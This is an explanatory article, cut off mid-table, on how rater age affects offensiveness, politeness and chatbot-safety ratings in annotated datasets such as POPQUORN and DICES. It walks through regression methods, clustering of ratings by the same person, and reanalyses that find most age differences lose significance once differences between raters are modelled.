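# Rater age effects in offensiveness, politeness and conversational safety ratings

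## How datasets record rater age and how an age effect is estimated

People who build filters for abusive comments, or chatbots meant to avoid harmful replies, depend on large collections of text that other people have already judged. The people who judge the text are called raters, or annotators in many papers. Each comment, email or conversation they judge is an item, which they often score from 1 to 5. A rater age effect is a difference between age groups in how they rate the same or comparable items. For example, there is an age effect if people over 60 rate Reddit comments as more offensive than people in their thirties do, whatever the reason. Researchers have looked for such effects mainly in ratings of how offensive or toxic a text is, how polite it is, and how safe a chatbot's reply is.

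POPQUORN, a dataset from the University of Michigan, uses typical rating questions. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked raters to imagine reading a comment on Reddit and to score it from 1 (not offensive at all) to 5 (very offensive). They also asked people to imagine getting an email from a colleague and to score it from 1 (not polite at all) to 5 (very polite). A high score is therefore unfavorable for a comment but favorable for an email, which makes the two sets of results easy to misread when compared.

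Researchers can look for an age effect only if a dataset lists each person's ratings separately. Most hate speech datasets instead merge the ratings of each item into one label. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hate speech and abusive or offensive language, in 36 languages. In 48 of them a simple majority vote decided the label, and nine left out items on which raters disagreed. Merging hides how much raters disagree. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), five people rated each comment for toxicity, and all five agreed on only 15% of comments. One tweet received two ratings of "very toxic", one of "moderately", one of "slightly" and one of "not at all". The median, "moderately toxic", doesn't show that one rater found the tweet not at all toxic.

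Wang and colleagues found that 78 of the 135 datasets report no rater demographics. Just under a quarter (33) report age, and the same number report gender, while 18 report education and three report political leaning. Probably fewer than 33 can be used to estimate an age effect, since a paper can report that its raters were between 20 and 35 without attaching an age to any single rating.

### The main datasets and their age bands

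Four collections besides POPQUORN and the toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues are relevant to rater age. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked raters whether chatbot conversations were safe, and released two sets, each named for the number of conversations it contains. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, gathered offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) describes the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, for which raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, were given 26 comments each in August and September 2019. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, studied raters' race, gender, politics and beliefs rather than their age, but beliefs that vary with age could explain an age difference.

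| Dataset | What raters judge | Scale | Raters | Items | Age record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPQUORN, offensiveness (Pei and Jurgens) | Reddit comments | 1–5 | 262 | 1,500 | Ten bands, 18–25 to over 65 |
| POPQUORN, politeness (Pei and Jurgens) | Work emails | 1–5 | 506 | 3,718 | The same ten bands |
| DICES-990 (Aroyo and colleagues) | Safety of chatbot conversations | No, Yes or Unsure on 24 questions | 173 (160 after quality checks) | 990 | Gen Z, millennial, Gen X and older |
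| DICES-350 (Aroyo and colleagues) | Safety of chatbot conversations | No, Yes or Unsure on 16 questions | 123 (104 after quality checks) | 350 | Gen Z, millennial, Gen X and older |
| D3CODE (Davani and colleagues) | Offensiveness of online comments | Five points | 4,309 | 4,554 | 18–30, 30–50, 50 and over |
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan | Five points | 17,280 | 107,620 | Six bands, 18–24 to 65 and over |
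| Measuring Hate Speech | Hatefulness of social media comments | Nine questions with five options, one with three | 11,143 | 50,070 | Age in years |
| Sap and colleagues | Offensiveness and racism of posts | Scores out of 5 | 641 in one study, 173 in another | 15 and 571 | Age not among the identities studied |

The figures for Measuring Hate Speech come from *Rating the Raters* (2026). *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) reports 8,472 raters and 39,565 posts for the publicly available version, so two analyses of the corpus may not use the same raters.

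The datasets divide age into different bands, which makes their results hard to compare. A rater who was 41 in 2023 would be in the 40–44 band in POPQUORN, 35–44 in Kumar and colleagues, 30–50 in D3CODE, and millennial in DICES (usually defined as born between 1981 and 1996). A 45-year-old and a 75-year-old share a band in DICES but are four bands apart in POPQUORN. If another dataset shows a difference between people in their forties and people in their sixties and DICES doesn't, the two may not disagree, because the DICES bands cannot show that difference.

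Researchers can sort exact ages into any set of bands but cannot recover exact ages from bands. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed four of the datasets in the table and sorted the ages in Measuring Hate Speech into POPQUORN's bands, so that a 26-year-old was placed in the 25–29 band. Band labels can also overlap, as in POPQUORN, where 25 appears in both 18–25 and 25–29. D3CODE's bands meet at 30 and at 50, so readers cannot tell which band includes a 30-year-old.

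Narrow age bands leave few people in each. POPQUORN's 262 offensiveness raters average about 26 per band. Older raters are also hard to find online. Davani and colleagues set a target of at least 15% aged 50 or over in every region because this group uses crowdsourcing platforms less. They ended with 795 out of 4,309 overall, but only 53 out of 530 in sub-Saharan Africa. In Kumar and colleagues' much larger sample, 3% were 65 or over. Pei and Jurgens reduced this problem by recruiting through Prolific, which supplies samples matching the US population by sex, age and race. Ages can also be missing. The age counts that Aroyo and colleagues print for DICES-990 add up to 117 of its 173 raters.

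The datasets differ as much in the questions they ask raters as in their age bands. Kumar and colleagues chose the word "toxic" after a pilot study in which people read it more broadly than "offensive" or "hateful". In D3CODE, half the raters received a definition of extremely offensive language and half relied on their own. These differences limit comparisons between datasets mostly to the direction and rough size of an age difference.

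### The basic regression

The obvious way to look for an age effect is to average the ratings of each band and compare. The trouble is that raters usually see different items. In POPQUORN each person rated 50 comments out of 1,500. If the over-60s happened to draw nastier comments, their average would be higher even if they judged exactly as everyone else did. Analysts therefore fit a regression, an equation that splits each rating into parts:

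rating = overall mean + age-band coefficient + item intercept + rater intercept + error

In an invented example, Ann and Ben are under 30, Cora and Dan are over 60, and all four rate the same three comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. Ann gives 1, 2 and 3. Ben and Cora each give 2, 3 and 4. Dan gives 3, 4 and 5. The younger pair average 2.5 and the older pair 3.5.

The analyst first picks a reference band, against which the regression compares all the others. If this is the under-30s, their coefficient is zero by definition, and the "overall mean" is their level on an average item, here 2.5. The coefficient for the over-60s is +1.0, the difference between their level and that of the under-30s. The item intercepts are −1, 0 and +1, because the first comment is milder than average for everybody and the third is worse. The rater intercepts measure how far each person is from the level of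 his or her own band. They are −0.5 for Ann and Cora and +0.5 for Ben and Dan. Dan's rating of 5 for the third comment is then 2.5 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.5. This leaves nothing for the error term, which in real data covers everything else, such as a misclick or a joke that one person got and another missed.

Researchers call an equation with intercepts of this kind a mixed-effects or multilevel model. The software treats the intercepts as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. It pulls each intercept partway towards zero, more strongly when a person or item has few ratings, so the results differ from the plain averages used above.

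If the other band were the reference, the coefficient would be −1.0 instead of +1.0, with the same data. This is trivial with two bands, but with ten it regularly misleads, because each coefficient measures the difference from one reference group and its significance test applies only to that difference. Pei and Jurgens used the youngest raters as the reference for POPQUORN's age bands. When Maurer and colleagues refitted the same offensiveness ratings with the over-65s as the reference, the coefficient for ages 25–29 changed from −0.19 to −0.30.

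The usual measure of how far to trust the one-point gap between the two pairs is the standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary if the researcher repeated the study with other people. The rater averages are 2 and 3 in the younger band and 3 and 4 in the older. Each band's average has a standard error of 0.5, so the difference between the bands has a standard error of the square root of 0.5² + 0.5², or about 0.71. A rule of thumb takes two standard errors on either side of the estimate, which gives a range from −0.4 to 2.4. With only four people, the proper range is wider still. The data are therefore compatible with a large age effect and with none. Ben and Cora, who are in different bands, agree on everything, so the whole gap comes from one mild younger rater and one harsh older one.

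Having the four raters rate a hundred more comments would hardly help, because the researcher would learn more about Ann and Dan but nothing about other people of their ages. Ratings by the same person resemble each other (clustering), so they carry less information about an age band than the same number of ratings by different people. A rater intercept accounts for this, and without it the standard error is usually too small. Not every study includes one. According to Maurer and colleagues, Pei and Jurgens used only item intercepts, and Kumar and colleagues used neither item nor rater intercepts.

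Some studies report age effects as odds ratios rather than points on a scale. Kumar and colleagues counted ratings of "moderately toxic" or above as toxic, then modelled the odds of a toxic verdict, with ages 35–44 as the reference band. If that band has a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic, an odds ratio of 1.2 gives another band a chance of about 55%. A coefficient of 0.2 on a five-point scale is the change in the average rating that would result if one rater in five moved up by a point. Odds ratios can't be converted to scale points at a fixed rate, because the odds depend on where the researcher put the cut-off.

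### Age and birth cohort

A 65-year-old rater has lived longer than a 25-year-old and also grew up at a different time. Researchers call people with similar birth years a cohort. In a dataset from a single year, birth year is that year minus age, so no regression can separate the effect of age from the effect of cohort. The same ratings therefore fit two explanations equally well. People may grow more sensitive to strong language as they get older, in which case today's 25-year-olds will too. Or each cohort may learn its standards young and keep them, in which case today's 25-year-olds will be as relaxed at 65 as they are now.

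To explain their offensiveness results, Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be more sensitive to offensive language and may also have had less exposure to the way people write on Reddit. They add that younger people are known to avoid swearing in front of their elders but not among themselves. Sensitivity could well come with age, while unfamiliarity with Reddit seems to depend more on birth year. These are reasonable guesses, but the POPQUORN data cannot distinguish between them. DICES records generations instead of ages, which does not help either, because relabeling an age band adds no information about the people in it.

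Repeating the study would help, but only partly. If researchers gave the same comments to new raters twenty years later, they could compare 45-year-olds from two cohorts, or follow one cohort from 45 to 65. But public standards may have shifted for everyone in the meantime. Because the year of the study always equals birth year plus age, a steady trend in any one of the three can be mistaken for a combination of trends in the other two unless the analyst assumes something from outside the data. Who signs up also matters, because a 70-year-old who rates comments online for money may be unlike most 70-year-olds. Matching the sample to the population by age and sex does not correct for this.

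### Averages, agreement and interactions

The coefficient in the basic regression measures how much higher or lower one age band rates items, on average, than another. In most papers, an "age effect" is this difference in averages, but bands can also differ in ways that leave their averages equal.

Suppose two younger raters both give a comment 3, while one older rater gives it 1 and another gives it 5. Both age bands average 3, so the age coefficient is zero, but the younger raters agree perfectly and the older raters disagree widely. In-group agreement, which measures how closely raters in the same band agree with one another, would show this difference. Cross-group agreement measures how closely raters in one band agree with raters outside it. If age shapes people's judgements, in-group agreement should be higher than cross-group agreement.

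Age can also matter for only some items or some raters. For example, older raters might score comments with slurs a full point higher than younger raters do but score all other comments the same, so a dataset with few slurs would show almost no average difference. Statisticians call this an interaction and test for it by adding a regression term that lets the age coefficient change with, say, the number of hateful words in the item. The age effect can also depend on other traits of the rater. In Measuring Hate Speech, Maurer and colleagues found that older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These opposite differences partly cancel when the two groups are pooled, so an analysis with a single age coefficient can show no age effect.

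## Offensiveness and politeness ratings by age in POPQUORN

Pei and Jurgens found that POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness scores both differed by rater age, by at most about half a point on the five-point scale. Neither score rose steadily with age, and some of the larger gaps were between neighboring age bands.

### The comments and the emails

The comments come from Ruddit, an older collection of 6,000 Reddit comments, each with an offensiveness score from −1 to 1. Pei and Jurgens dropped comments with links or quotations, and those with fewer than four words or more than 100, then drew 1,500 from the remaining 5,658. They guessed that a rater's background would matter most for borderline comments, so they sampled the middle of the scale more heavily than the ends. They report taking 10% from the least offensive quarter of the scale, 30% and 50% from the two middle quarters, and 20%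 from the most offensive quarter. (These shares add up to 110%, so at least one must be wrong.) If their guess was right, the age differences in POPQUORN are larger than they would be for plainly harmless or offensive comments.

The 262 raters were each given 50 comments and produced 13,036 ratings, an average of 8.7 per comment. The median rater took 13 minutes, or about 16 seconds per comment, so the ratings reflect first impressions.

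The emails come from managers at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Of the 3,718 emails, 1,372 are originals. The other 2,346 are new versions by a separate group of 257 people, whom Pei and Jurgens asked to make Enron emails sound more polite. Another 506 people each rated 50 emails in random order, giving 25,042 ratings, or 6.7 per email. The originals averaged 2.8 and the rewritten emails 3.6. This 0.8-point difference is roughly what an email gains when someone tries to make it more polite, so it is a useful comparison for the age differences below.

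Raters for both tasks earned $12 an hour on Prolific. Pei and Jurgens asked about age and other background only after raters had finished the task, and let them decline to answer. Over 95% of the offensiveness raters filled in the questionnaire. Prolific matched the samples to the US population, but not on education. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, count 171 college-educated people among the 262 offensiveness raters and 334 among the 506 politeness raters. That is about two thirds in each task, well above the share of American adults with a degree. The regressions adjust for education, but the samples may still include few older people without degrees.

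Raters often disagreed about the same text. Pei and Jurgens measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.29 for offensiveness and 0.43 for politeness. An alpha of 0.29 means, roughly, that two ratings of the same comment differ only 29% less than two random ratings from the whole dataset. The averages are more dependable than the individual ratings, and each comment's mean offensiveness rating correlated at 0.67 with its original Ruddit score.

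Low agreement is consistent with an age effect but doesn't show one, since people of the same age may disagree just as much. In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) calculated how much of the variation in ratings comes from the text and from the rater's recorded background. Differences between texts accounted for 29% of the variation in offensiveness ratings and 44% in politeness ratings. These figures are close to the two alphas, as one would expect, because both measure how far a rating depends on the text. All recorded background, including age, accounted for 2.9% of the variation in offensiveness and 1.4% in politeness. In both tasks, more than half of the variation came from neither source.

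### The published age coefficients

Pei and Jurgens fitted a regression for each task with terms for age, gender, race and education and an intercept for each item. The age coefficients therefore compare people who are alike in gender, race and education. The reference rater is an Asian man aged 18–25 with a high school education, whose expected rating is 2.00 for an average comment and 3.17 for an average email.

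The POPQUORN paper doesn't give the number of raters in each age band. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, sampled three ratings per item from both tasks and counted them by age. Because nearly every rater rated about 50 items, each band's share of those ratings is close to its share of raters. The estimates in the table use these shares. Standard errors are in parentheses.

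| Age band | Offensiveness coefficient | Raters (estimate) | Politeness coefficient | Raters (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | 0 (reference) | 29 | 0 (reference) | 56 |
| 25–29 | −0.185 (0.043) | 26 | +0.291 (0.030) | 41 |
| 30–34 | −0.165 (0.041) | 31 | +0.078 (0.028) | 54 |
| 35–39 | −0.142 (0.040) | 31 | +0.169 (0.031) | 38 |
| 40–44 | −0.037 (0.043) | 24 | +0.137 (0.029) | 53 |
| 45–49 | −0.087 (0.044) | 23 | +0.296 (0.031) | 43 |
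| 50–54 | −0.141 (0.046) | 18 | +0.305 (0.030) | 45 |
| 54–59 | +0.001 (0.039) | 37 | +0.198 (0.029) | 49 |
| 60–64 | +0.309 (0.050) | 15 | +0.249 (0.029) | 54 |
| Over 65 | +0.117 (0.042) | 28 | +0.209 (0.028) | 72 |

Some of the age labels overlap. According to Schäfer and colleagues, the overlap between 50–54 and 54–59 was already in the survey question, so a 54-year-old could have ticked either. Both they and Maurer and colleagues label the youngest band 18–24, which suggests that the overlap at 25 is only an error in the original paper. Taken literally, the labels also leave out anyone aged exactly 65. These problems affect too few people to change the overall pattern.

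Offensiveness ratings dip and then jump with rater age. People in their late twenties and thirties rated comments as less offensive than the youngest raters did. This gap nearly closes at 40–44, opens again at 50–54 and is gone at 54–59. Ratings are 0.31 points higher in the next age band, then 0.19 points lower among the over-65s. That drop is as large as the gap between the youngest raters and those in their late twenties.

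Every older band rated emails as more polite than the youngest band did, but age made little consistent difference after that. People aged 25–29 rated them 0.291 higher than the youngest band and people aged 50–54 rated them 0.305 higher, but the difference was only 0.078 for those aged 30–34. The drop of 0.21 between the late twenties and early thirties is as large as the difference between the youngest raters and the over-65s. With around 40 or 50 people in a band, chance seems a more likely explanation than a real drop at 30 that later reverses.

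The widest age gap in offensiveness doesn't appear in the published table, because neither of the two bands is the reference. It takes a subtraction:

0.309 − (−0.185) = 0.494

On the same comment, then, people aged 60–64 gave about half a point more than people aged 25–29.

The importance of a half-point gap depends on how much ratings of the same comment vary. Pei and Jurgens don't report a standard deviation for these ratings, but it can be estimated from their standard errors. The regression uses about 246 raters, because 16 belonged to categories too rare to include, and so about 12,300 ratings. With that many ratings, split about evenly between men and women, a standard error of 0.020 for the difference between the sexes implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. The gap of 0.494 is then about 0.45 standard deviations. If one person from each band rated the same comment, the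 older one would give the higher rating about 62% of the time, assuming a bell curve and ignoring ties. For an over-65 and someone from the youngest band, the figure is 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The same calculation for politeness gives a standard deviation of about 1.1, so the largest coefficient, +0.305 at 50–54, is about 0.28 standard deviations. It is also less than half of the 0.8-point difference between rewritten and original emails.

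The 0.494 gap is less certain than the paper's method would make it appear. That method would give a standard error of about 0.05, but it does not account for clustering. The 60–64 band has only about 15 people, so a few unusually sensitive individuals could produce much of the gap. The gap is also between the highest and lowest of ten bands, and some band would rank highest even if age had no effect. In the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues, no age coefficient for offensiveness remained statistically significant once the regression included rater intercepts.

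Pei and Jurgens summarize their offensiveness results by saying that people over 60 tend to give higher scores than middle-aged people, but their regression compares each age band only with the youngest. The coefficients do point in that direction. The four bands from 40 to 59 average −0.07 and the two oldest average +0.21, a gap of 0.28. The size of the gap depends on which bands are compared, since the over-65s are 0.26 above people aged 50–54 but only 0.12 above people aged 54–59. The summary also leaves out that the youngest raters found the comments more offensive than people in their late twenties and thirties did, so someone who read only the summary would probably think that scores rise steadily with age.

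The paper reports that all older age bands rated emails as more polite than the youngest band did, which is the comparison the regression tested. This does not show that people rate emails as more polite the older they get.

### Age compared with race, gender and education

The coefficients for different traits are not directly comparable because each trait has its own reference group. A fairer comparison uses the gap between the highest and lowest groups within each trait.

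| Trait | Largest gap in offensiveness | Largest gap in politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.494 (60–64 above 25–29) | 0.305 (50–54 above 18–25) |
| Race | 0.589 (Black above Hispanic) | 0.192 (Black above Asian) |
| Gender | 0.235 (men above non-binary people) | 0.048 (men above non-binary people) |
| Education | 0.067 (graduate above college degree) | 0.145 (high school above college degree) |

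Race seems to matter slightly more than age for offensiveness, but the Hispanic figure is unreliable because it comes from only five or six people, by the counts of Schäfer and colleagues. Without the Hispanic raters, the largest racial gap is 0.288, between Black and White raters. Leaving out the small 60–64 band similarly reduces the largest age gap to 0.302. So age and race matter about equally in this task, and which matters more depends on about twenty people.

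The large gender gap in offensiveness ratings is also weakly supported, because it comes from about seven non-binary raters. Men and women gave almost the same ratings, with women 0.022 points lower (standard error 0.020). Both groups have well over a hundred people, so their similarity is much better established than any difference between two age bands. Education made no clear difference to offensiveness ratings.

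Of the rater traits, age shows the largest gap in politeness ratings. Hu and Collier reached the same ranking with a regression on a sample of 600 cases from the politeness task. They removed one trait at a time and measured how much less of the variation the regression explained. Removing age lowered the figure by 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 each for race and occupation, 0.2 for education and 0.1 for gender. The raters' background explained only about 3% of the variation in that sample, and age accounted for most of that.

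Both comparisons slightly favor age, because a trait with ten groups is more likely to produce an extreme group than a trait with three, and can fit more of the noise in the data. With 600 cases, some of the 1.9 points could be due to chance. Still, race also has several groups and explained much less, so age probably matters more than the other recorded traits for politeness ratings.

### The two tasks together

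A strict rater would give comments high offensiveness scores and emails low politeness scores, and a lenient rater would do the reverse. A rater who tends to choose high numbers would score both high.

Raters aged 25–39 appear more lenient than the youngest band, rating comments as less offensive by 0.14 to 0.19 points and emails as more polite by 0.08 to 0.29 points. Raters aged 45–54 show a similar pattern. A general tendency to give high or low scores cannot explain this, because it would move both ratings in the same direction. The differences could equally mean that the youngest raters are strict. They gave emails the lowest politeness scores of any band, and only raters over 60 rated comments as clearly more offensive than they did.

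Raters over 60 are neither strict nor lenient by this test. They rated the comments more offensive and the emails more polite than the youngest band did. They may react more strongly to both rudeness and courtesy, or they may just choose higher numbers on any scale. A habit of choosing scores about 0.2 points higher would be enough to produce the over-65s' differences from the youngest band in both tasks (+0.117 for offensiveness and +0.209 for politeness). In that case, their higher offensiveness scores would not be evidence that they were more offended. The same doubt applies to race, since Black raters scored higher than Asian raters by almost identical amounts on the two scales (+0.184 and +0.192).

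Having the same people rate both comments and emails could settle this by showing whether those who give high offensiveness scores also give high politeness scores. POPQUORN doesn't allow this comparison because different people did each task. Its results for over-60s come from about 43 people who rated Reddit comments and about 126 others who rated office emails.

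## Why differences between raters make age effects uncertain

Pei and Jurgens's regression has no rater intercepts, so its standard errors are about as small as they would be if each rating came from a different person. How much this understates the uncertainty depends on how many ratings each person gave and how much people of the same age differ from one another.

### How clustering inflates uncertainty

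After the regression accounts for the comment and the age band, the remainder of a rating is the rater's personal level (which a rater intercept estimates) plus a part that changes from comment to comment. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, measures the spread of this remainder, and ρ (rho) is the share of that variance that comes from personal levels. ρ is also the correlation between two ratings by the same person. In the invented example of Ann, Ben, Cora and Dan, ρ was 1 because personal levels accounted for everything that the comment and the age band did not.

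Averaging many ratings by one person shrinks the changing part, because its ups and downs partly cancel. It does nothing to the personal level. If σ² is the remaining variance and a person gives m ratings, the variance of that person's average is

σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/m

If m different people had given those ratings, the variance of the average would be only σ²/m. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the variance inflation:

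variance inflation = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of ratings per rater and ρ is the share of the remaining variance that comes from raters' personal levels. The standard error is the square root of a variance, so it grows by the square root of the variance inflation. With 50 ratings per person, even a ρ of 0.05 inflates the variance by a factor of 3.45, which nearly doubles the standard error.

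The formula applies to traits that stay the same across all of a person's ratings, such as age, race or education. It doesn't apply to a comparison of two comments rated by the same people, because each person's general tendency to rate high or low cancels out.

### POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings with rater intercepts

Maurer and colleagues fitted the POPQUORN offensiveness regression twice, with the same rater traits. The first version had only item intercepts, as in the original analysis, and the second added rater intercepts. Both compared each age band with the over-65s. The table gives standard errors in parentheses. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the age band did not really differ from the over-65s. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

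| Age band | Item intercepts only | Item and rater intercepts | p-value with rater intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | −0.115 (0.042) | −0.122 (0.151) | 0.42 |
| 25–29 | −0.300 (0.045) | −0.297 (0.159) | 0.06 |
| 30–34 | −0.279 (0.042) | −0.277 (0.150) | 0.07 |
| 35–39 | −0.256 (0.042) | −0.262 (0.148) | 0.08 |
| 40–44 | −0.150 (0.043) | −0.148 (0.155) | 0.34 |
| 45–49 | −0.201 (0.044) | −0.200 (0.158) | 0.21 |
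| 50–54 | −0.256 (0.047) | −0.265 (0.167) | 0.11 |
| 54–59 | −0.114 (0.040) | −0.113 (0.142) | 0.43 |
| 60–64 | +0.196 (0.051) | +0.190 (0.180) | 0.29 |

All nine age bands differed significantly from the over-65s in the model without rater intercepts, but none did once the intercepts were added. The coefficient for ages 60–64 barely changed, from 0.196 to 0.190, but its standard error rose from 0.051 to 0.180 and its p-value from 0.0001 to 0.29. The coefficients are similar in both models because nearly everyone rated 50 comments, so each person has about the same weight in each model.

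As with age, the gap between Black and Asian raters kept its size, but its p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 0.24. Every other significant difference by race, gender or education also lost significance.

Maurer and colleagues do not report the variance inflation or ρ, but both follow from the standard errors for ages 60–64 by simple arithmetic:

inflation = (0.1797 / 0.0506)² ≈ 12.6

ρ = (12.6 − 1) / (50 − 1) ≈ 0.24

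The inflation is almost the same for the other eight bands, between 12.6 and 12.8. So about a quarter (ρ = 0.24) of the variation that remains after allowing for the comment and the recorded traits comes from differences in raters' personal levels. Since the standard deviation estimated earlier for these ratings is about 1.1 points, personal levels have a standard deviation of about 0.54 points. Two people from the same age band would typically differ in their personal levels by about 0.6 points, which is more than the widest gap between any two age bands.

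An inflation of 12.6 also means that 50 ratings by one person provide about as much information about age as one rating each from four people. The 60–64 band has about 15 raters and 750 ratings, equivalent to about 60 independent ones. Counting people instead of ratings gives the same standard error. Raters' averages over 50 ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.56, so comparing 15 people with the roughly 28 over-65s gives a standard error of 0.56 × √(1/15 + 1/28), or about 0.18.

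### What the offensiveness data can still support

A non-significant difference may still be real. Allowing two standard errors either way, the gap between the 60–64s and the over-65s could be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.55, and the gap between the 25–29s and the over-65s anywhere from −0.62 to 0.02, which includes quite a large age effect. With standard errors near 0.18, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two age bands only if the true difference were about half a point or more.

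The three age bands from 25 to 39 come closest to significance, at 0.26 to 0.30 points below the over-65s. Together they are weaker evidence than they seem, because all three are compared with the same 28 or so older people. If those people happened to be unusually sensitive, all three gaps would widen.

Maurer and colleagues also did not test Pei and Jurgens's claim that people over 60 give higher scores than middle-aged people. Testing it involves pooling age bands, which puts more people in each group. A rough calculation from the refitted coefficients and the estimated band sizes puts the over-60s about 0.23 points above people aged 40–59, with a standard error of about 0.10, which would just count as significant. However, Pei and Jurgens may have chosen 60 as the dividing line after seeing where the scores jumped, which would make the difference look stronger than it is.

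The widest gap, between ages 60–64 and 25–29, is still 0.49 points with rater intercepts, or about 2.7 standard errors. This would be significant as a single comparison, but it is not unusual for the highest and lowest of ten bands. If the bands were of similar size and there were no real age differences, the highest and lowest would be about 2.2 standard errors apart on average, and more than 3.2 apart one time in twenty. A rough joint test of all ten bands gives a p-value of about 0.15.

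One analysis with both kinds of intercept did find a link with age, but for a different outcome. Schäfer and colleagues measured how far each person's rating was from the ratings GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same text. For offensiveness, this distance was about 0.01 points larger for each additional year of the rater's age (p < 0.01 for both models). A 40-year age difference would therefore correspond to about 0.4 points, though the published figure is rounded, so the difference could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

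This result is some evidence that age matters. A single slope also uses every rater at once, so it can detect a steady trend that comparisons between small age bands would miss. But distance doesn't show whether older raters scored higher than the language models, scored lower, or disagreed more among themselves. All the recorded traits together explained only 1.4% to 1.6% of the variation in distance.

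### A stricter test with hundreds of possible effects

In their main analysis, Maurer and colleagues looked for characteristics of raters and texts that predict ratings. Their model for POPQUORN's offensiveness task included the raters' recorded traits and 113 text features, such as the share of words with negative sentiment. It also included interactions between traits, and between traits and text features, for a total of 455 effects. The model for Measuring Hate Speech had 677 effects. Both models had an intercept for each item and each rater.

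With so many effects and a limited number of raters, some effects would look important by chance. Maurer and colleagues dealt with this by using Bayesian regression, in which the analyst specifies how plausible different values of an effect are (the prior) and then updates this with the data. They used a horseshoe prior, meaning they assumed that most effects are close to zero but a few may be large. This prior pulls small or uncertain estimates almost to zero and leaves large, certain ones nearly unchanged.

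This is easier to see with a simpler prior, a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. Under that prior, an estimate of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.02 shrinks only to about 0.26, but the same estimate with a standard error of 0.15 shrinks to 0.03. The horseshoe differs mainly in having a sharper peak at zero and longer tails, so it shrinks weak effects more and strong ones less.

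Maurer and colleagues counted an effect only if its 90% credible interval excluded zero. Given the model and the prior, the true value has a 90% probability of lying in this interval. Seven effects met this criterion in POPQUORN (five text features and two interactions), and 15 did in Measuring Hate Speech (11 text features and four interactions). A main effect is one that doesn't depend on another variable, like the coefficients in the table above. No rater trait, including age, had a main effect that met the criterion in either dataset.

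This is a strict test of age. The late-twenties coefficient of −0.30 (standard error 0.16) is the kind of estimate that the prior pulls to zero. The model also codes age as an ordered variable, with terms for a straight-line trend and for curves, so a jump confined to ages 60–64 would probably be spread thinly over several terms. The POPQUORN model also includes occupation, and being retired overlaps so much with being over 65 that their effects are hard to separate. Maurer and colleagues call the approach conservative, although a 90% interval is slightly more lenient than the usual 95%.

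The Measuring Hate Speech result comes from more raters than POPQUORN's, but from only part of the corpus. Maurer and colleagues kept comments that had at least three raters who had each rated at least ten comments, and they dropped raters with missing or conflicting answers. This left 17,693 ratings from 1,385 of the 11,143 raters. An age difference of half a point would be easier to find among 1,385 people than among POPQUORN's 262, so the lack of a main effect here is stronger evidence against one, though it can't rule out a small effect. The ratings in this analysis use a three-point scale, so the coefficients are not comparable with POPQUORN's.

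Maurer and colleagues checked the POPQUORN model by comparing six versions of it, which combined three settings of the prior with two ways of treating the five-point scale, as a continuous measure or as ordered categories. The estimates from any two versions correlated at 0.91 or higher. But every version used a horseshoe prior, so the check does not show how many more effects would have remained with less shrinkage. The refitted regression has no such prior, so it is a more direct test of whether POPQUORN's original age coefficients hold up.

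The large model allows for differences in raters' overall rating levels, but not in how individual raters react to particular kinds of text. One of its interactions is between age and the number of hateful words in a comment. If some people react more strongly to slurs for reasons unrelated to age, clustering can make this interaction look more certain than it is, as it does for age itself. Adding random slopes, which model these individual reactions, would help, but Maurer and colleagues judged this computationally infeasible. The POPQUORN model took more than four days to run even without them.

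### The politeness ratings

No published reanalysis appears to have added rater intercepts to the regression for POPQUORN's politeness ratings. The email raters also gave 50 ratings each, so the same problem must arise, but its size depends on how much these raters differ in their usual rating levels.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that raters differ as much as they do in the offensiveness task. Every standard error would then be multiplied by the square root of 12.6, or about 3.55. The largest age coefficient, 0.305 for ages 50–54, would have a standard error of about 0.11 instead of 0.030 and would still be about 2.9 standard errors from zero. The smallest coefficient, 0.078 for ages 30–34, would be less than one standard error from zero. Five of the nine age bands would still be more than two standard errors above the youngest raters.

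All nine coefficients use the same reference band of about 56 young raters, so if that group were unusually strict, all nine would be higher. A single comparison between the youngest raters and everyone else is a better summary. On the same assumption, that gap is about 0.21 points, with a standard error of about 0.08. This gap in politeness ratings is therefore probably better supported than any age difference in offensiveness ratings, mostly because nearly twice as many people rated politeness.

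Raters might differ more in how high or low they usually score politeness than offensiveness. In the regressions by Schäfer and colleagues, the rater intercepts had a standard deviation of 0.30 to 0.32 for politeness and 0.23 to 0.27 for offensiveness. This is only weak evidence, because the regressions measured how far ratings were from a language model's ratings, not the ratings themselves. The politeness coefficient for ages 50–54 would fall below two standard errors if ρ were above roughly 0.5, about twice its value for offensiveness.

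### Which studies allow for differences between raters

Few of the studies relevant to rater age include rater intercepts, and the main exceptions measure something other than age differences in average ratings.

| Study | Method | Item intercepts | Rater intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Logistic regression on toxicity verdicts | No | No |
| Pei and Jurgens | Regression on offensiveness and politeness ratings | Yes | No |
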